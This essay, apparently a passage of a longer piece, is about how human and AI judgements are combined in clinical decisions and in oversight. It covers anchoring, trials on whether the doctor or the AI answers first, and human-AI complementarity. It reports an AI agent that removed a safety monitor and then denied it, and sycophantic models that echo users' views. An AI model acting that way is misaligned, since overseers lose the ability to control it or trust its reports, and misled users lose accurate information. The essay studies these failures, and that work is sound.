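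Milli and colleagues' inferring robot would not send the email if it predicted that the user would regret it. OpenAI's approach gives up some of the benefit of catching people's mistakes so that a model with an incomplete picture of the user does less damage. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

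By default, though, a model should approach questions of fact objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like the answer. For the patient with weak kidneys, this means the AI should put the risk of dialysis at 5% however much he fears it, and accept his refusal if he still doesn't want the scan.

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down, and to voice any disagreement openly. This requirement doesn't depend on the model thinking that the person is probably right. If training instils it reliably, it should hold even when a model is confident that it knows better, which is when deference based on uncertainty stops working.

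Training may not do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

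## How should human and AI judgement be combined in oversight?

In a single conversation, an AI can't control how the user frames a message. An organisation that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, such as a hospital reading scans or a company checking AI outputs for errors, can decide in advance who gives an opinion first, what each party sees, and what is recorded.

The main difficulty is deciding whether the AI should see the person's view before it answers. Seeing it gives the AI information only the person has, but mixed with guesses, and the AI may anchor on both. If the AI never sees it, its answer stays independent but leaves that information out. The person faces the same choice about when to look at the AI's answer.

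### Recording a judgement before seeing more

Forensic scientists met this problem long before hospitals had AI. An examiner who has already looked at a suspect's fingerprint may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls the order in which the examiner gets information:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down its features.
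2. Only then does the examiner look at the suspect's print and compare the two.
3. The examiner may revise the first description, but has to record the change, and the original stays on file.

The examiner never sees facts with no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession. The examiner sees relevant information only after writing down an initial judgement, so the information can't have influenced it. A doctor and an AI can work the same way if each records an estimate before seeing the other's.

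*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists. In one, they saw the AI's findings straight away, and in the other, they recorded their own diagnosis first. The risk of anchoring was higher when they saw the AI's findings straight away. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but relying on it improved their diagnoses only marginally because they also accepted its mistakes. The two workflows took about the same time.

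### A trial of who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after answering questions about written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could then revise.

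Doctors averaged 75% before any help from the AI, 82% when they saw its output after making their own assessment, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher. When doctors saw the output second, reading it raised their score on those items in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

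The trial also showed that the AI was anchoring on the doctors' answers. The AI had been instructed to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. Everett and colleagues took 29 doctors' initial answers and looked for their diagnoses in the AI's supposedly independent analyses. The AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given the doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when it had been given only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers planned this check only after reading the transcripts, and it covered two of the six cases, but the difference between 14 matches out of 29 and 1 out of 29 is unlikely to be due to chance.

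It is therefore safer for the software to run the AI on the case, and save the result, before the doctor's text goes in.

The trial is weaker evidence on whether the doctor should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer. Every fact about the patient was in the written case, so the doctors had no private information to overlook by anchoring on the AI. Since the AI was also more accurate than they were, following it usually helped. At a bedside, a doctor who reads the AI's answer first may stop looking for information the AI doesn't have.

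### How far newer models follow a doctor

Models released after GPT-4 differ a great deal in how much a clinician's view changes their answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. Expert lists included the correct diagnosis, and misleading lists omitted it.

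After reading the expert list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Copying the list alone could have produced that gain, so the gain doesn't show that the models reasoned better. The misleading list lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

Resistance had a drawback, as it did in the training experiments. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Without extra reasoning, the model gave up a wrong diagnosis 86.4% of the time when a clinician argued for the right answer, and it gave up a right diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong answer. With more reasoning, these rates fell to 26.3% and about 6%.

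One remedy was to add a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure. GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when working alone and 65.1% after seeing the misleading list. The added sentence closed that gap without reducing the benefit of the expert list. But in these cases the model could check every suggestion against the written facts. If a hospital added the same sentence to every message, the AI might also discount a doctor who had good reasons to be sure but had not written them down.

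Running the models repeatedly also helped. Of the misleading next steps that could have killed the patient, the models repeated 32.1% at least once in 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps recommended in more than half of the runs would therefore remove most of the repeated dangerous steps, while keeping 73.1% of the experts' helpful ones. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnosis before entering the clinician's.

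### Asking only for what the person knows

After the person and the algorithm have answered separately, the organisation still has to extract the person's private information from their answer. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking the person how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only the person has, rather than asking them for a full forecast.

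The reason is that a full forecast makes people redo the algorithm's work. Suppose sales depend on past patterns, which the software reads perfectly, and on local events that only a planner knows about. The events typically move sales by 100 units, and the planner's estimate of their effect is typically off by 50. If the planner also has to work out what the past patterns imply, that adds a separate random error of 100. The software then gives the planner's answer the best possible weight. The error that remains is

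remaining variance = (variance of event effects × variance of planner's error) ÷ (sum of the two)

| What the planner gives | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 units |
| A full forecast | 75 units |
| An adjustment for local events | 45 units |

The planner has the same private information in the last two rows, but random error in the full forecast obscures it. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the advantage of asking for an adjustment instead of a full forecast grows with people's random error in reading the shared data and shrinks with their error in judging the private part. There is no advantage when the forecaster is perfectly consistent, because the algorithm can then subtract the shared part exactly. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

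Asking people how much they would adjust the algorithm's prediction may also correct a habit. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people blend their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time, whether or not they know anything extra. If they are asked for an adjustment and know nothing extra, the obvious answer is zero.

For this to work, people need to know what information the AI has already used. A doctor who doesn't realise that the AI has read the D-dimer result will count it a second time, so the screen should list the AI's inputs. Doctors should answer a second question about whether the AI has misread anything, because a doctor who simply interprets the record better than the AI has no private fact to report.

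People may also adjust too far. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie split professional forecasters' revisions into the part that public information explains and the remainder, and found that the forecasters overreacted to the remainder. An organisation that keeps records can correct for this. If planners have usually adjusted by 200 units when the real difference turned out to be 120, the software should multiply new adjustments by 0.6.

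In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the private information was the patient's history, including the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. Privacy rules and logistics make these records hard to collect for training an AI. The history helped radiologists. The AI's predictions didn't help on average, but they improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

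Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more would go to a radiologist with the prediction if radiologists combined it correctly with their own reading. Until they do, it can be better not to show them the prediction, even when it contains useful information.

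### Do people still add to stronger models?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments on earlier AI systems. According to that summary, teams of people and AI often did worse than one of the two working alone, and people found it harder to add value when the AI was better than they were.

Since then, AI has come to outperform humans on many more tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomised trials, including Everett and colleagues', in which doctors working with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. These tests show little reason to have a doctor read a written case that a strong model has also read. They don't measure what a doctor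 adds by examining the patient, because the doctors in them didn't examine patients.

Rating AI outputs is closer to what AI safety researchers mean by oversight, which is people checking what an AI produces or does. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They had the AI answer each question 50 times and used the share of valid answers that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

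The AI's confidence was at most 62% on 280 sentences. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving only those sentences to people corrected about 30 more answers than it made wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping raters with the hard sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and the quotations it selected, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

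Some of that last gain may have come from practice. The raters who reached 91.3% took part later than those who reached 89.3%, and some had done the task before. In a later round, experienced raters brought the combined system to 90.3% without any help. By then the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which slightly inflates the result.

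The approach has not worked as well on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. Sending selected questions to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones, and no better than chance on the deception questions. The raters were members of the public, and experts might have helped more.

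In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose 3,957 questions on which AI still made many mistakes, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. A Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3% and the human majority on 62.5%. People were right and the model wrong on another 12.7%, so a referee who always picked the right side would have scored 78.0%.

That ceiling makes the opportunity look larger than it is. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the model's mistakes, and a perfect referee would pick out those correct answers too. The items where exactly one side was right are more informative. The model was right on 55% of these, so a human objection should have weakened confidence in the model's answer considerably but would not usually have justified reversing it. It would be sensible to send such cases for a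 closer look.

None of the automatic rules for choosing between two sources came near the best possible score. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Replacing people with a second AI would not have solved the problem, because Sonnet and Gemini shared mistakes with each other more often than either shared them with people.

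People's answers were less useful for catching the AI's errors when the AI had helped them. Without help, raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. After seeing up to three candidate answers with reasons, they were right on only 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues did not establish that the help caused this drop, but the drop is consistent with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found.

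Jain and colleagues' system seems to have succeeded because the AI's confidence showed which cases people judged better than the AI did. When confidence doesn't show this, an organisation can look for groups of cases that the models can't tell apart and check whether people can, as Alur and colleagues did with X-rays.

### When the AI's own view comes back as evidence

All these calculations assume that the human's judgement is partly independent of the AI's, which may stop being true in daily use. Suppose an AI reads a patient's record and estimates a 25% chance of a lung clot. The doctor reads this and, having noticed nothing else, writes "suspected lung clot" in the notes. The next day an AI reads the notes and treats the entry as a doctor's independent suspicion, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Its estimate rises to 57%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. This is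 another case of correlation neglect, in which the AI counts its own output as new evidence.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths analysed the part of this loop that runs from the AI to the user. They imagine a user who updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule but doesn't know that the AI picks examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user states.

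Suppose users give hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B 40%, and 60% of them state A to the AI while 40% state B. If A is true, 80% of examples are red; if B is true, 20% are. The AI supplies an example typical of the stated hypothesis, so 56% of users see a red one and raise A to 86%, while 44% see another colour and lower A to 27%. The average is still 60%, so the users as a group have learned nothing. But after ten examples, a user who states A every time will have seen about eight red ones, and should then put the odds at about 6,000 to 1 in favour of A, whether or not A is true.

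Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
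|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if every dropout had failed, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%. The task was abstract and short, so the size of the effect may differ for beliefs people care about. The experiment also didn't test the second half of the loop, in which the user's inflated confidence goes back to an AI as evidence.

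Everett and colleagues' trial shows how an AI could make doctors more confident by repeating their own diagnoses back to them. In one group, the AI often repeated the diagnoses that doctors had just given it and presented them as its own analysis. Afterwards, 97% of the doctors in that group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

In AI development, the loop can run through training. If raters who see a model's answers start to repeat its mistakes, and the developer trains the model on their ratings, the training reinforces the mistakes that the raters approved. Shi and colleagues warn that this could happen with models more capable than the people checking them.

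The remedy is to record the order of events. If the file shows what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer, a later AI can treat that opinion as evidence. It should give almost no weight to agreement recorded afterwards, unless the doctor also reports a new fact.

### Choosing a procedure

The designs differ in what they keep independent, how much private information survives, and what they cost.

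| Design | Independence | Private information | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's answer first | Only the AI's answer is independent | Lost if the person stops looking | Low |
| AI sees the person's answer first | Only the person's answer is independent | Reaches the AI mixed with guesses | Low |
| Both answer separately, then compare | Both first answers are independent | Kept in the person's answer, but mixed with other errors | A person on every case |
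| Both answer separately, then the person adjusts for private facts | Both first answers are independent | Kept, and separate from the shared data | A person on every case, plus records to scale the adjustments |
| AI answers, and people take the cases where it is unsure | Both are independent if people don't see its answer | Lost wherever the AI is sure | A person on some cases, about 15% in Jain and colleagues' study |

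The last design suits work such as fact-checking, where people and the AI can consult the same sources and the AI's uncertainty shows where it is weak. It suits a hospital ward badly, because an AI's confidence depends on the data it has. The AI can be confident in a 10% estimate that doesn't account for the patient's visibly swollen calf. On a ward, the fourth design is worth the extra time, at least for decisions where a missed fact could be fatal.

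An organisation that can't afford to have a person review every case can still have people judge a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, without seeing its answer. If their judgements predict outcomes that the AI missed, the organisation can see what it loses by leaving these cases to the AI and which kinds should go back to people.
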